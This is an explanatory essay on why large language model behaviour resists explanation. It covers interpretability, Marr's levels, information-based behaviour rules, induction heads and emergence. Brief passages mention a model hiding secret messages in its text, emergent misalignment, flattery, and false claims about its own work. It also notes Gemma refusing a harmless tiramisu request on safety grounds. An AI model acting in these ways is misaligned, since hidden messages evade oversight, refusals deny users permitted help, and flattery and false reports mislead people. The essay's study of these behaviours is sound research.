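# Why large language model behaviour resists explanation: complexity, emergence and the problem of defining what to explain

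## What is still unexplained when every number in a language model is known?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a piece of text continues. Such models underlie ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and they now write software, prove theorems and give medical advice. Anyone with a copy of a model can read every number in it, stop the calculation at any step and run it again. But nobody can explain in general terms why a model does most of what it does. Researchers disagree about what prevents such explanations, and about whether a general explanatory science of these models is possible.

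### How a model turns text into a prediction

The program first cuts the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and replaces every token with a list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. Much of each layer consists of simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers called weights, or parameters, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The weights stay the same for every text, while the neurons' outputs, called activations, vary with the text. Other components, called attention heads, carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The program uses the last layer's activations to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

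The program then has to pick one token. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes the usual method as a weighted random draw, governed by a setting called temperature. At temperature zero, the program should always pick the most likely token. It adds its choice to the text and repeats the whole calculation for the next token, so a one-paragraph answer takes a hundred rounds or more. No single step is mysterious, because each uses only multiplication, addition and a few simple functions.

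The weights come from training. They start out random, and the model's output is gibberish. The training program takes a passage of real text, compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts each weight slightly to make that token more likely. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Developers usually then train the model further on example answers and graded attempts, which turns a predictor of text into an assistant.

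People choose the number of layers and neurons in a network, the connections between them, the function each neuron applies, the measure of error and the learning algorithm, as the philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024) explain in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*. Nobody chooses the weights, so there is no one to ask why each has the value it does, whereas the programmer who wrote an ordinary program can be asked the reason for each line. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, acknowledges the same about its own models in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025).

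### Full access, and still no answer

Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023) point out in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* that a researcher can store the complete state of a model at every step and knows exactly how one state leads to the next. The researcher can also alter a copy without harming the original, and measure the model without disturbing it. Neuroscientists have no comparable access to a brain. These advantages depend on having the model's files, and an outsider who can use a model only through a company's interface lacks most of them.

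Even at temperature zero, a model may not repeat its output exactly. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that one large open model, asked 1,000 times to talk about Richard Feynman at that setting, produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses agreed for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". They diverged because computers round as they add, so the order of additions can change the last digits, and that order depended on how many requests the server was handling together. With arithmetic that kept the order fixed, all 1,000 texts were identical, though in a separate speed test the server took 42 seconds to do work that normally took 26. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) fairly calls exact repetition a tractable engineering problem.

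In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied people who used chatbots for medical advice. Two users sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that needs emergency treatment. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

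An engineer who had the weights and the random draws could replay both conversations and print every activation. The printout would be a complete causal record, but a doctor reading it would still not know which difference between the messages mattered, whether the same thing will happen to the next patient, or what to change to prevent it.

A single pair of conversations might differ only because of random sampling. To rule that out as far as possible, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, switched off random sampling in 13 models. They gave the models factual questions and mathematics problems in their original wording and in reworded versions, which they had checked for unchanged meaning. Average accuracy changed only slightly, typically by less than five percentage points. Yet on up to 23 percent of questions, a model's answer to the original wording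 was marked right when most of its answers across all versions were marked wrong, or the reverse. One small model had this mismatch on 23 percent of questions even though its accuracy was exactly the same on the original wording as by majority verdict, because the answers it lost and the answers it gained cancelled out.

Stronger models were steadier. GPT-4.1 showed such a mismatch on about 3 percent of school mathematics problems, but on 14 percent of a set of factual questions. GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3 were the newest models tested, and both are old by now, so current rates may well be lower. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports that four models showed no reliable shift in the decision pattern under study across 262 reworded questions. But this result is about averages, which Faghih and colleagues also found to be stable, so we can't tell from it how many individual answers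 flipped.

### What a "why" question asks for

Part of the difficulty is that people who ask "why did it do that?" can want different things. In the haemorrhage case, one person may want the internal mechanism, meaning the parts of the network that produced the advice and how they interacted. Another may want to know what function the model computes, whatever parts compute it. The model might map combinations of symptoms to a degree of urgency, or react to a few alarming phrases. A third may want the training history, meaning the texts and graded answers that gave the model this tendency. A hospital might be content with a behavioural rule, such as "messages that call the headache sudden get sent to emergency care", provided the rule predicts new cases without anyone having to run the model.

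Holtzman and colleagues favour the behavioural rule as a starting point and define it precisely in terms of information. They also cite cases where training history helps to explain behaviour. Repeated documents in the training data help to explain why models leak passages of it, and the presence of several languages helps to explain why models can translate without having been taught to. Neither explanation involves looking inside a network. But having one of the four kinds of explanation does not guarantee having the others. A rule can predict behaviour well without revealing the mechanism, a mechanism traced for one prompt may not help to predict what happens on the next, and knowing where a tendency came from is not enough to predict when it will appear.

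Cognitive science faced a version of this problem long ago. In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels at which one can understand a system that processes information, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies them to language models. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves and what the ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level concerns the procedure and internal representations that reach or approximate that solution, and the implementation level concerns their physical form. Marr's example was a cash register. Arithmetic describes what it computes and explains why the order of the items doesn't change the total. Which procedure it uses to add is a separate question, as is whether gears or chips carry out that procedure.

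Ask why Claude answers 95 to the question "what is 36+59?", and each level gives its own reply:

| Marr's level | Why does the model answer 95? |
|---|---|
| Computational | Because 95 is the sum, and a good predictor of text must get sums right. |
| Algorithmic | Because one path estimates the rough size of the sum while a parallel path works out its last digit, and the two combine. |
| Implementation | Because these weights, applied to these activations on a chip, made the token for 95 the likeliest. |

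All three are true. The second comes from Anthropic's researchers, who traced the calculation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the school method of carrying the one. The researchers guess that it learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but learned to do them some other way. Asking a model how it got an answer is therefore not a reliable way to find an explanation at the algorithmic level.

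A description at the computational level states only what task a system performs, but it can still predict errors. Ku and colleagues describe work by McCoy and others, who reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the correct answer is common in text, even in tasks where this ought to be irrelevant. McCoy's team had GPT-4, a model from 2023, count letters. It was correct 97 percent of the time when the right answer was 30, but 17 percent of the time when it was 29. Counting to 30 is no easier than counting to 29, but 30 presumably appears more often in writing. This explanation relies on the training objective alone and requires no examination of neurons, but it doesn't identify where in the calculation the count went wrong.

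Marr's scheme is difficult to apply to networks. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that someone who has not yet interpreted a trained network can describe its algorithmic level only trivially: the representations are the lists of activations, and the algorithm is the entire calculation from input to output. This description amounts to the engineer's printout. A cash register's designer can state the procedure it follows, but for a language model, finding a meaningful procedure is the research problem. Ku and colleagues also accept that the distinction between algorithm and implementation is less clear in networks.

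### One output or the whole system?

Even a good explanation of how a model adds 36 and 59 covers only one sum. Kästner and Crook argue that this is the wrong scale for safety. People who deploy an AI system need to know how it will respond to inputs nobody has tried, and there are far too many possible inputs to test. Most methods in explainable AI account for one output at a time. LIME, for example, fits a simple model around a single classification to show which features of the input mattered most. Other methods tell a person what change in their data would have reversed an automated decision. Both kinds of explanation are useful, but Kästner and Crook hold that no number of them adds up to an account of how the system's parts work together, and that only such an account supports predictions about unfamiliar inputs.

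Kästner and Crook's main example is CLIP, a network that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this weakness. A method that highlights influential regions of the image would correctly identify the label, but would not explain why it outweighed the apple. Inside the network, researchers found neurons that respond both to images and to written text. These neurons help explain the error and give reason to expect it with other objects and labels. Kästner and Crook ask the reader to imagine a similar weakness in a system that scans for weapons at an airport.

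The example is good, but it does not fully support the conclusion. A fact about one group of neurons explained a family of errors, which is much more than explaining one output but still far from explaining CLIP. The case shows that a useful explanation has to carry over to new inputs. The better argument for explaining the whole system seems to be that calling it safe means claiming it contains no dangerous response anywhere, and a partial explanation can't rule out such a response in the part it omits. Kästner and Crook do not ask for an explanation of every parameter, and they grant that no account of a system's internals will predict all its effects in a social setting.

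They recommend mechanistic interpretability, research that explains a network by identifying its internal parts and how they interact. Sharkey and colleagues say it differs from earlier work in trying to explain how a model solves a whole class of problems, rather than why it made one particular decision. Much remained unexplained in 2025, when Anthropic reported that its tracing method captured only a fraction of the computation even on short, simple prompts, and that a person needed a few hours to analyse a prompt of a few dozen words.

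### Three difficulties that are easy to confuse

People who doubt that we can get from a model's numbers to an explanation of its behaviour tend to give three reasons, often together: the models are too big, their behaviour is emergent, and nobody has said what is to be explained. Each problem can occur without the others and needs a different remedy, so an argument based on one should not rely on evidence for another.

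The most obvious obstacle to explaining a language model is its size. GPT-3, from 2020, already had 175 billion weights, and no one could use an explanation that mentioned them all. But the number of parts is a poor guide to how long an explanation must be. Kästner and Crook describe how Olah and colleagues studied the part of an image network that detects curves. It involves more than 50,000 weights, but a few sentences can describe it. Simple edge filters feed rough line detectors, these feed detectors of lines and early curves, and those combine to detect curves. One of the researchers then set the weights of a fresh network by hand to follow that description, and it responded to images much as the original did. It is unclear whether a whole language model could be explained as briefly, especially if networks store many unrelated features on top of one another, as the superposition hypothesis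 proposes.

A complex system has very many interacting parts, and its overall behaviour is hard to derive from the parts one at a time. Emergence is the appearance in such a system of properties that a few higher-level variables can describe. For example, the height and speed of a wave describe something about the sea that no single water molecule has. Holtzman and colleagues, building on a definition by Newman, stress that such properties are hard to predict from the parts, and they count language models as complex systems for this reason.

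Small networks can also surprise researchers in this way. Sharkey and colleagues describe one that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. The task was well defined and researchers could inspect every weight, but they understood only in retrospect that the network used Fourier transforms, a technique from the mathematics of waves.

The last difficulty concerns the explanandum, the thing an explanation has to explain. Holtzman and colleagues imagine that every laboratory releases all its models tomorrow. Researchers would learn many things, such as how large ChatGPT is, but they would still struggle to explain how it can write a short story for almost any prompt, because nobody can say how anything, including a person, writes a short story. Better instruments for looking at neurons would not supply that description. Researchers do not know what to look for in the network because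 they have not agreed on what a right answer is or what it would mean to have found the procedure, as they have for addition.

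## What exactly should an explanation of a language model explain?

Researchers often try to explain how a language model works before they have established what it does. Holtzman and colleagues made this complaint in a 2023 paper, which the *Journal of Social Computing* published in June 2025. They want researchers to ask first what models do, then how they do it, and only then why.

One example concerns the lists of numbers, called vectors, that represent words inside a model. Several teams noticed that these vectors cluster in a few directions. They took this for a defect and tried to fix it. Later work suggested that the clustering may not limit what a model can express, and may even help. The measurements were sound, but nobody had linked them to anything the models did badly, so it was hard to tell whether the clustering was a fault or harmless.

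### The Newformer

Most of today's language models are Transformers, which use attention heads. Holtzman and colleagues imagine that a company releases a "Newformer", which works on completely different principles and has no attention heads. It beats every Transformer on the vast majority of tests. The training data are public, but training cost so much that not even the company can afford to repeat it, and smaller versions don't behave like the original. How should anyone study it?

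Tools that trace attention would not work on a model without attention. A similar problem arose when Transformers replaced recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and kept a running memory. Researchers had learned to visualise the "gates" that controlled this memory, but Transformers have no such gates. Holtzman and colleagues add that researchers switched to Transformers without ever having a theory of what recurrent models could and could not do.

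Tests that use only inputs and outputs would still work. A researcher could misspell words in the Newformer's prompts and count the extra errors, as Belinkov and Bisk did with translation systems in 2017. Others could check whether phrases repeat more often in its output than in its training data, or how many worked examples it needs to learn a new task. With a set of such tests, researchers could begin studying any new model the day it came out.

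In practice, findings about one network's internals have applied to other designs better than the thought experiment suggests. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared Transformers with Mamba, a design that carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. Most of the features it isolated were similar in the two, and Mamba's circuit for continuing repeated text was structured much like the Transformer's. But Mamba is a mild test, because it learns by the same gradual adjustment of weights as a Transformer, whereas the Newformer has parts that this method can't adjust.

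*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared different models' internal representations on an index where 1 means a perfect match. They scored 0.875 before the point where the models settle on an answer, and 0.274 after it. Findings about how models take in a prompt should therefore carry over to other designs, but findings about late-stage reasoning probably won't. The Newformer worry thus seems justified for the late stages, which matter most for understanding behaviour.

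### What benchmark scores leave out

The Newformer would arrive with hundreds of benchmark scores, each from a fixed set of tasks with a marking scheme. Holtzman and colleagues argue that such scores show how well a model performs but rarely what it is doing, just as nobody could work out a bicycle's gears from its performance figures. In a well-known test, systems had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and researchers later found that they could do well using only the second sentence. Standard marking schemes for image captions rewarded systems for mentioning objects that weren't in the picture, because those captions were closer in wording to the reference captions.

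Benchmarks are also a poor way to find behaviours that nobody has thought of. People found that typing "TL;DR" after an article made GPT-2, a model from 2019, produce a summary. They found this by reading what the model wrote, and nobody could measure how well it worked until afterwards.

In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, Holtzman and Tan (2025) separate prompt engineering, the search for whatever wording works, from prompt science, which makes claims about a model's outputs that an experiment could refute. They say the behaviours most worth finding are ones that looked unlikely beforehand but turn out to be reliable. One of their examples is shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A single score for cipher ability would have hidden how unevenly an early version of GPT-4 handled them. It could decode such ciphers but had trouble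 encoding them, and its performance dropped sharply unless the shift was 1, 3 or 13, the values people commonly use on the internet.

Holtzman and Tan overstate the case when they credit prompting with virtually every major advance in what models can do. Someone noticed that "let's think step by step" helps models with mathematics, but it took mathematics benchmarks to show that it did. Holtzman and colleagues still regard benchmarks as the best way to compare results across laboratories. They propose building tests out of behaviours. If researchers found that a model could hide secret messages in its text, for example, they could test that ability in poems, computer code and every other task they already had.

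### Measuring how much a rule explains

Holtzman and colleagues define a behaviour as a metamodel, a simpler model that predicts some aspect of what a language model will do. The language model, *M*, takes an input and some random draws and produces an output. The behaviour, *B*, takes the same input and returns a prediction about one aspect of the output, such as the probability that the answer will get stuck repeating itself.

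They measure its worth in bits. The entropy *H* of an outcome is the average number of bits needed to record it, which is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. The mutual information *I* between the model and the behaviour is the uncertainty that the prediction removes:

*I*(*M*; *B*) = *H*(*M*) − *H*(*M* | *B*)

The last term is the uncertainty that remains once you know what *B* predicts.

In an example with invented numbers, a model falls into a repetition loop on 10 percent of prompts. The uncertainty about whether the next prompt will cause a loop is then 0.469 bits. Someone proposes that lists of over twenty items cause loops. Such lists occur in 20 percent of prompts, and loops follow in 40 percent of those but in only 2.5 percent of the rest. The uncertainty is 0.971 bits for prompts with a long list and 0.169 bits for the others, a weighted average of 0.329 bits. The rule therefore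 explains 0.140 bits, or about 30 percent of the original uncertainty.

This covers only one aspect of the output. The full formula concerns the whole text, and a rule with a yes-or-no answer can remove at most one bit of uncertainty about that text. Holtzman and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state which aspect a rule predicts and how much of the information in the output it accounts for.

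The measure has an awkward winner. If a model makes no random draws, a copy of the model predicts every output perfectly and gets the highest possible score, yet nobody has learned anything. Holtzman and colleagues call this case degenerate. They borrow a remedy from statistics, the principle of minimum description length, which favours the hypothesis that gives the shortest total description of itself and the data. The best behaviour is the one that minimises

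|*C*(*B*)| + α*H*(*M* | *B*)

where |*C*(*B*)| is the length of the rule in bits, written in some code *C*, and α sets how much weight to give the remaining uncertainty.

In the invented example, "list of over twenty items" has 25 characters, or 200 bits at eight bits each. It saves 0.140 bits per prompt, so the saving outweighs its length once α exceeds about 1,430. A copy of GPT-3, at 16 bits for each of its 175 billion weights, would take up 2.8 trillion bits, but it too would score better than the rule if α were above roughly 8.5 trillion. The formula makes the preference for simplicity explicit, but the researcher still has to decide how strong that preference should be.

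The researcher also has to choose which inputs to count. Imagine a second group of users who include long lists in only 1 percent of their prompts, with the same model and the same rule:

| Illustrative figures | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with a long list | 20% | 1% |
| Prompts that end in a loop | 10% | 2.9% |
| Uncertainty without the rule | 0.469 bits | 0.188 bits |
| Uncertainty with the rule | 0.329 bits | 0.177 bits |
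| Share explained | 30% | 6% |

The same explanation of a model can be good for one distribution of inputs and poor for another. Holtzman and colleagues consider an extreme case, the "mechanistic distribution", in which every possible input is equally likely. Nearly all possible inputs are gibberish, so a rule about lists or topics would be almost useless there. They think this distribution comes closest to the aims of people who want to reverse-engineer the whole network. A hospital would do better to focus on the messages its patients send, while someone defending a model against attack has to consider strange strings that no ordinary user would type.

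The measure also ignores how much an output matters, which is a less obvious problem. If a model gives lethal advice once in 100,000 answers, the uncertainty about that event is roughly 0.00018 bits per answer, and even a perfect rule for predicting it can't remove more than that. A rule that predicts when the model uses bullet points would score far higher. Researchers can avoid this by deciding in advance that lethal advice is the aspect to predict, but then they have chosen what to explain without using the formula.

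### From copying to induction heads

Holtzman and colleagues' main example of a behaviour that led researchers to a mechanism is copying. A summary has to reuse names that were not in the model's training data, so in 2017 engineers added a copying component to a recurrent network. Two years later, Al-Rfou and others noticed that Transformers copied names from their input although nobody had designed them to. Researchers then looked inside the models and found attention heads that do the copying, including induction heads.

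An induction head works with a second head in an earlier layer. Suppose a text mentions "Ms Okafor" and later reaches "Ms" again. The earlier head has marked each token with the identity of the token before it. At the second "Ms", the induction head attends to the token marked as following "Ms", which is "Okafor", and raises the probability that "Okafor" comes next. The two heads do this for any two tokens, including ones that never appeared together in training.

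The history is less tidy than Holtzman and colleagues' version. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) explain in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that they first found these heads from the bottom up, by mathematically analysing tiny one- and two-layer models. But they then defined an induction head by its behaviour, as any head that, given a repeated random sequence, attends to the token that followed the current token last time and makes it more probable.

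Olsson and colleagues' broader hypothesis was that induction heads produce most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text. They measured in-context learning by comparing the model's error at the 500th token with its error at the 50th. Across 34 Transformers, induction heads formed during the same short period of training in which in-context learning rose sharply, and design changes that shifted one also shifted the other. In small models, removing the heads greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, they acknowledged that their evidence was mainly correlational.

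In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) reached a different answer. They used the more common meaning of in-context learning, in which a model sees ten worked examples of a task and then must do an eleventh. They tested 12 models and compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes which task the examples illustrate. Few heads belonged strongly to both groups, but heads that scored high on one measure tended to score fairly high on the other, so removing one group could easily damage the other.

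Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed induction heads while keeping the strongest function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion weights, this hurt accuracy about as little as removing heads at random. Removing function-vector heads while keeping induction heads hurt accuracy badly. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, removing induction heads did more damage in all but the smaller models, though the gap narrowed as models grew. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that the choice of measure was the biggest reason for the disagreement.

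This is the best evidence I know of — that is, the clearest available case — for Holtzman and colleagues' central claim.

Two careful teams asked what produces in-context learning and found different mechanisms because they had defined in-context learning differently. This difference also counts against a detail of Holtzman and colleagues' account, which attributes in-context learning to induction heads without distinguishing the two definitions.

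The answer differs for other tasks. When the task was to predict artificial token sequences, in *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing the induction heads reduced two small models to guessing and severely impaired a third.

The same behaviour can also have different mechanisms. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes Transformers with a built-in copying component, an idea from 2017. These models repeated random sequences more accurately than ordinary models of the same size, but had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in the ordinary models. Although both kinds of model copy, the explanation that induction heads do most of the copying is true only of the ordinary ones.

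### Do human words fit?

Every behaviour discussed so far has an English name. Holtzman and colleagues expect such names to keep working, because models that learn to imitate human text should show patterns that humans can perceive. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue the opposite in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, on the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently, even where they seem to share a concept. For example, OpenAI researchers found a neuron that tracked whether a review was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues object that this name encourages people to assume the neuron tracks what they mean by sentiment, when what it tracks is probably systematically different.

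Their remedy is to coin new words. They add a word to a model's vocabulary, leave every existing weight alone, and adjust only the list of numbers for the new word until prompts that contain it produce the desired kind of answer. One experiment tried to capture what Gemma, a small open model from Google, counts as a good answer. Gemma scored its own answers, and the researchers trained the new word on the contrast between the best and the worst. When prompts used the new word to ask for "extremely good" answers, Gemma scored its answers at 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones. Asked for an extremely not good tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused on safety grounds. Refusals were often its lowest-scoring answers, so the experiment did reveal a little about what Gemma counts as good.

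Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing whether ordinary words are enough in a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They trained new words for seven concepts, such as flattery and brevity, and asked Gemma what each one meant. Then they put its reply into the prompt in place of the new word. On average, the new words moved Gemma's answers 92 percent of the way from its usual behaviour to the training examples. Gemma's longer English descriptions moved them 83 percent of the way, and the first one-word synonym it offered moved them only 25 percent.

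Ordinary language did nearly as well as the new words when whole descriptions were allowed. This is limited evidence against new words, because people had picked the seven concepts and naturally picked ones that English can express. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim also accept that a long description may be possible for any concept, but they argue that people can't easily think with it or combine it with other ideas. Description length makes this precise, because a rule's length depends on the code it is written in, and a good new word makes some rules much shorter.

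In the oddest result, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word trained to produce one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. An English speaker would be unlikely to predict this from the meaning of "lack", so a search limited to sensible instructions would probably have missed it.

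### Searching for behaviours automatically

Software can now do much of the searching for odd behaviour. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) describes a catalogue, released by the research group Transluce, of more than 1,300 patterns of such behaviour in six open models. One program used the model's internals to evolve prompts towards a given behaviour, while another generated and tested prompts in bulk. A second model then judged each answer against a list of yes-or-no questions. Some behaviours appeared in 1 percent of answers to a prompt, others almost every time.

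People still decided what to look for, such as harm to users or false claims about what the model had done. They also had to correct the judge, because an early version counted advice to put ice on the skin as encouragement of self-harm, and the search programs tended to exploit such errors. Psychologists have long asked whether a test measures what it is named after, a question they call construct validity.

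*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes an OpenAI method for finding faults in ChatGPT without a list of faults to look for. Language models search real conversations for places where the user's mood worsens, then assess whether ChatGPT caused it. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain breaches of OpenAI's published rules for its models. In one of the faults found, ChatGPT ended eight replies in a row with the same offer of help. Each reply was acceptable on its own, so a test that marks replies one at a time would have passed them all. The method is presumably worse at finding faults that users enjoy, such as flattery.

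Comparing two models is another way to find behaviours to explain without listing them in advance. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) used 1,000 prompts from real users. A language model noted how two models' answers to each prompt differed, and software grouped the notes into claims of the form "Model A does X more than Model B". *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares the internals of models with different designs and looks for features that only one of them has. It presents its results as leads that other methods have to check. Either approach could in principle find unexpected behaviours such as emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task makes it misbehave broadly. But neither can reveal a behaviour that both models share.

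Even a behaviour with a clear name can be hard to study if it is rare. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) chose behaviours that a simple text search can detect, such as swearing or switching to Chinese characters, with frequencies from one answer in ten down to one in 100,000. They generated a billion answers from a small model to learn what typical examples looked like, then tested methods for producing such examples with less computation. Instructing the model to show the behaviour took little computation, but the examples were unlike the ones it produced without being told to. Training it on genuine examples gave more faithful results, but finding enough of them took too much computation. An explanation based on the instructed examples might describe why a model swears when told to, but not why it occasionally swears on its own.

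### Does a rule that predicts also explain?

A falling barometer predicts a storm but doesn't cause one. Mutual information can't distinguish causes from mere predictors, because it measures only how well one thing predicts another. In the invented example, long lists might predict loops only because people who paste in long lists also tend to paste in badly formatted web pages, and the bad formatting causes the loops.

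Holtzman and Tan reasonably answer that a researcher can change the prompt and see what happens, which is a true experiment. For example, adding a long list to a clean prompt and removing one from a messy prompt would show whether lists or formatting cause the loops. A rule that survives such tests explains outputs in terms of inputs and lets researchers predict what would happen if the input were different. Holtzman and Tan expect researchers to find the anomalies through prompting and to work out what produces them through mechanistic interpretability.

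In the WeirdChat catalogue, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a Chinese model, replies in Russian to an English question about sacrificing one person in a lifeboat. Anyone can rerun the prompt and count how often this happens, but Chowdhury and colleagues say they don't yet know why it does. They suggest varying parts of the prompt, tracing the behaviour to training data, or looking inside the network. Varying the prompt might show that the model replies in English once the unusual formatting is removed. That rule would be useful, but it wouldn't explain why the formatting leads to Russian.

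## Are language models emergent systems, and does emergence prevent explanation?

People often call a model's behaviour emergent when its developers neither planned nor expected it. They may mean that the behaviour surprised them, that it appeared suddenly as models grew, that nobody can predict it without running the model, or that nobody could deduce it from the model's parts even in principle. These claims have different consequences for explanation.

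### Anderson's argument about size

The modern discussion of emergence takes its slogan from the physicist Philip Anderson's paper *More Is Different* (1972). Anderson accepted what he called reductionism, the view that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but rejected constructionism, the view that anyone who knows those laws can therefore work out what large systems will do.

His simplest example is the ammonia molecule, a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at its tip and three hydrogen atoms at its base. The nitrogen passes through the base to the other side and back about 30 billion times a second, so on average the molecule favours neither side, as the symmetry of the underlying laws requires. Hydrogen phosphide is twice as heavy and flips at a tenth of the rate. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, doesn't flip at all, and every sugar molecule that a living thing makes spirals the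 same way. The same laws govern ammonia and sugar, but a chemist describing sugar needs the idea of a left-handed or right-handed molecule and can ignore flipping.

Anderson concluded that each scale needs its own concepts, and that finding them is as fundamental as finding the underlying laws. He did not conclude that large systems are inexplicable, and most of his examples are things physicists had explained.

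### Weak and strong emergence

Philosophers distinguish two kinds of emergence that are often confused. *Varieties of Emergence* (Chalmers, 2002) calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if nobody could deduce the truths about it from truths about its parts, even in principle. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case. A weakly emergent phenomenon is merely unexpected, given the rules its parts follow. He lists neural networks among the systems whose high-level properties can be deduced from low-level ones, perhaps with great difficulty. A language model's outputs are not strongly emergent, because the weights, the input and the random draws determine every token.

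In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) defines the weak kind more strictly. A large-scale state is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rules for the parts and the starting conditions, but only by simulating the system step by step. He illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only if two or three are. The R pentomino, a starting pattern of five living cells, spreads and changes for 1,103 steps before it settles down, and as far as anyone knows, the only way to find that out is to run it.

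Language models look similar, since the sure way to learn what a model will write is to let it write. But Bedau adds that weak emergence doesn't prevent us from finding laws. In the Game of Life, a "glider" is a group of five cells that travels diagonally across the grid. Nobody can tell in general whether a given random grid will soon produce one, but we can run many random grids and measure how often gliders appear. This gives a small statistical law that also applies to grids nobody has run yet. Holtzman and colleagues' behaviours are laws of this type. Bedau also warns that a step-by-step derivation can be too detailed for anyone to follow and can hide a simpler explanation at a higher level. The engineer's printout of the haemorrhage conversations had this problem.

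### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave "emergence" a narrower meaning in machine learning. In the paper, an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller models. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion weights scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems, and scores rose sharply at that size.

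Another of their cases is a test called Word in Context, on which even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one worked example. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights and no major change of design, later did better than chance. If abilities can appear only at large scale, experiments on small models may give no warning of dangerous abilities in larger ones.

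Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a ten-token answer counts as right only if every token is right. If each token is independently right with probability *p*, the whole answer is right with probability *p*¹⁰. When *p* rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the score on whole answers rises from about 0.11 to 0.60.

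| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens in ten | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.001 |
| 0.65 | 3.5 | 0.013 |
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 0.107 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.599 |

Each row improves on the one above by the same 1.5 tokens, but nearly all the gain in the last column comes at the end. A small test can also make the ability look absent. On 100 questions, the model in the top row would score zero about nine times out of ten.

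Real tokens aren't independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, so the formula is only an approximation. They checked it on four GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved steadily with size. When they kept the strict scoring but added many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, they found that two all-or-nothing scoring rules accounted for more than 92 percent of the abilities others had labelled emergent. When they scored Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the right answer, the jumps disappeared.

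Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They warned that exact-match scoring can hide gradual progress. On six BIG-Bench tasks, small models assigned more probability to the correct text as they got larger, even while their scores stayed near chance. They thought this explanation was incomplete because jumps also appeared in classification tasks, where a model doesn't have to get a long string of tokens right.

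All-or-nothing scoring is often the right choice. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a user who needs correct sums will see a sudden improvement even if accuracy on individual digits rose gradually. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that such a jump needn't reflect a sudden change in the model, and that someone tracking the smoother measure could have predicted it.

### Jumps that survive a smooth measure

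Some jumps in performance remain when the scoring method changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) describes tests on two collections of exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval. Performance rose sharply once a model's general error at predicting text fell below a certain level, whether the researchers counted correct answers, used the Brier score, or recorded the probability of the correct answer.

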